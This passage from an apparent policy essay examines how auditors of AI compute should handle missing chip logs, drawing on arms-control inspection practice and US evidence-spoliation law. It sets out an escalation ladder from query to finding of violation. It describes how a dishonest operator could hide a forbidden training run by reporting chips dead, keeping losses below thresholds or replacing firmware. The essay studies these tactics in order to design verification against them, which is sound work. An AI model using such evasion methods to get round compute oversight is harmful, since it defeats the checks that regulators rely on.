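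Shavit treats refusal as itself a sign of guilt. This is reasonable because refusing is a choice, while a log may be lost by accident. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can likewise presume a violation when the inspected party doesn't cooperate. But an operator can disguise a refusal by claiming that the log was lost, so barring the auditor from examining the wreckage or failed boards, or from talking to the repair staff, should also count as refusing.

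**Inspecting more chips** takes some of an honest operator's time but doesn't imply wrongdoing. Raising the monthly sample from six chips to 60 would almost certainly catch the original forbidden run, and would have about an 89 percent chance of catching a run of 10^25 FLOP over 90 days. It would do little against the dishonest operator if the chips falsely reported dead were no longer on the registry. The extra inspections should therefore include the boards of chips reported dead and a search for unlisted chips.

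**Penalising every loss** encourages operators to keep copies, but a flat fine can't deter concealment. At $1,000 a log, ordinary failures would cost the example fleet about $1 million a year, and the fire would cost another $1 million. Erasing the logs of all 12,900 chips in the forbidden run would cost $12.9 million, but the run's computing time is worth about $56 million at $2 per chip-hour, so a cheater would pay the fine. A fine large enough to deter the cheater would punish the operator that had the fire far more than it deserves.

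**Investigating only large losses** is Shavit's proposal for the chip registry. If many of one owner's chips are lost or destroyed beyond recognition, the auditor or an international consortium can investigate whether the owner is lying. The fire would trigger an investigation, and the honest operator could probably clear itself. The dishonest operator's 20 extra losses a month might not trigger one, because they barely exceed the normal spread of 17. A running total would reveal them, because after a year they would add up to 240, about four times the spread of 59 expected if the months are independent. The expected number of losses has to come partly from other fleets, because an operator that cheats from the start can make its false losses look normal.

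The best combination is to count missing time as full use, keep a running total, and require the operator to produce the failed boards. If any of these raises a concern, extra inspections can follow. A small fine for failing to keep copies is also reasonable, as long as nobody treats it as a punishment for concealment.

### Lost evidence in US courts

Courts face a similar problem when one side in a lawsuit loses emails or files. A judge may allow an adverse inference, which means presuming that the lost evidence would have harmed the side that lost it. According to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the legal journal *Judicature*, federal appeals courts used to disagree about whether carelessness was enough to justify this inference. Four had concluded that it could be, and a fifth had in at least one situation.

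A December 2015 revision of Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure settled how federal courts should treat lost electronic information. The rule applies when a party should have preserved information for a lawsuit, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and can't restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the court may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm. The court must find that the party intended to deprive the other side of the information before it may presume that the information was unfavourable to that party, tell the jury to do so, or decide the case against that party. Allman (2024) calls this requirement "specific intent".

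The federal court in Washington, D.C., applied the milder part of the rule in *Borum et al v. Brentwood Village, LLC et al* (2019). An employee of one plaintiff, One DC, had deleted relevant data after the lawsuit began. The defendants asked the court to dismiss One DC from the case. The court didn't find that One DC had intended to deprive them of the data, so it awarded them only some of their fees and costs.

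An operator that is careless with all its logs will lose harmless ones as readily as incriminating ones, so the loss is weak evidence of what they contained. Deliberate deletion is stronger evidence that the logs were incriminating, because an operator deleting logs on purpose has a reason to choose those.

In the case of the fire, the rule would require nothing if another site had copies of the logs. If the operator had unreasonably failed to make copies, it might have to pay for the extra inspections. A presumption of guilt would require evidence that someone had destroyed the logs on purpose.

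The revised rule covers only electronic information, so a US court could treat the loss of a chip more severely than the loss of its log. The same distinction makes practical sense in an audit system, because memory can fail without warning, but an operator can easily keep a dead board in a locked room.

The court rule is an incomplete model for chip logs because of two differences. The first is when the duty to preserve records begins. In *Fast v. GoDaddy.com LLC et al* (2022), a federal judge in Arizona who had chaired the committee that developed the revision explained that spoliation, the legal term for destroying or failing to preserve evidence, can occur only after something has triggered a duty to preserve it. A retention rule for chip logs would create that duty as soon as the chip wrote a record, even if no one expected a lawsuit.

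Proving intent is the harder problem because an auditor dealing with a foreign government usually can't demand internal messages or question staff under oath, as a court can with a company. If every serious response required proof of intent, a government could avoid one indefinitely by presenting concealment as carelessness. The auditor should need evidence of intent to accuse an operator of deliberately destroying logs, but not to declare that too much computing time is unexplained.

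### From a query to a finding of violation

Baker and colleagues set out a series of increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence. Adapted to missing logs, it could look like this:

| Step | When to take it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Any gap | The auditor contacts the chip, its management controller and the network operator |
| Request for explanation | Entries still missing after a week | The operator has two weeks to supply certificates, repair records and other copies |
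| Focused investigation | An abnormal running total, a missing board, or a log lost after the draw | The auditor inspects more chips, examines boards and power records, and suspends deletion |
| More intrusive checks | The investigation leaves a substantial gap unexplained | Selected people examine job records and code that they normally couldn't see |
| Restriction or pause | Unexplained time could cover a forbidden run, or may still be growing towards one | Suspect chips lose some capabilities or stop |
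| Finding of violation | Proof of a forbidden run, deliberate destruction or a refusal | The regulator or treaty body decides on penalties |

The query should resolve most gaps. For the rest, Baker and colleagues point to the permanent consultative commissions in arms control, where experts from both sides discuss ambiguous events before anyone makes an accusation. A similar commission could agree in advance on how many logs are expected to be lost and how much that number normally varies, which would prevent an argument about statistics during an investigation.

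A focused investigation can be expensive for both sides. Nuclear inspectors sometimes respond to an unclear finding by having a whole facility's inventory re-established. Baker and colleagues argue that the expense also gives operators a reason to keep good records. Avellar and Grunewald propose a similar step for export checks, with further investigation or an on-site audit if a chip arrives late or shows signs of tampering.

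The more intrusive checks can begin with the operator's own employees. Baker and colleagues suggest letting the most relevant staff compare the declared work with what they know, and giving the auditor direct access to code only as a last resort. The tests on the trusted cluster could also report more than a pass or fail, though this would increase the risk of revealing secrets.

Pausing the whole example fleet would cost about $4.8 million a day at $2 per chip-hour, so restricting the chips should come first. Gomes proposes limiting a chip's capabilities after a missed check-in, and IAPS suggests slowing its links to other chips until the owner shows that its activity is legitimate. These measures work only if the firmware can enforce them. If the operator has already replaced the firmware, someone has to switch the chips off and confirm that they stay off.

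In the month with 130 losses, the query might find no network fault. The operator would then have two weeks to explain, and the auditor could ask for ten boards. If all ten were genuine and faulty, the case could close, but the losses would stay in the running total. If two were missing, the auditor would ask for all 130 and look for the missing chips. A pause would be excessive at this stage, because 50 hidden chips alone would need more than 60 years to complete the forbidden run.

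An operator might keep each month's losses just below the level that triggers an investigation. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties for repeated ambiguous violations, or penalties that apply with some probability. For missing logs, a fairer version would make the operator pay for more frequent copies and inspections whenever the running total of losses stays high. This would cost an honest operator with unreliable hardware some money, but each later failure could then destroy fewer days of logs.

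Finally, the auditor should state exactly what has been established. A matching transcript or a recovered snapshot can prove a forbidden run. Evidence that someone wiped a log after the draw can prove deliberate destruction, even if nobody learns what the log contained. A refusal can violate the inspection rules even without proof of a forbidden run or deliberate destruction. If none of these applies and the missing time still exceeds the limit, the auditor should report that compliance could not be verified. Restrictions may continue on the basis of that finding, but it should not lead to a penalty for illegal training.
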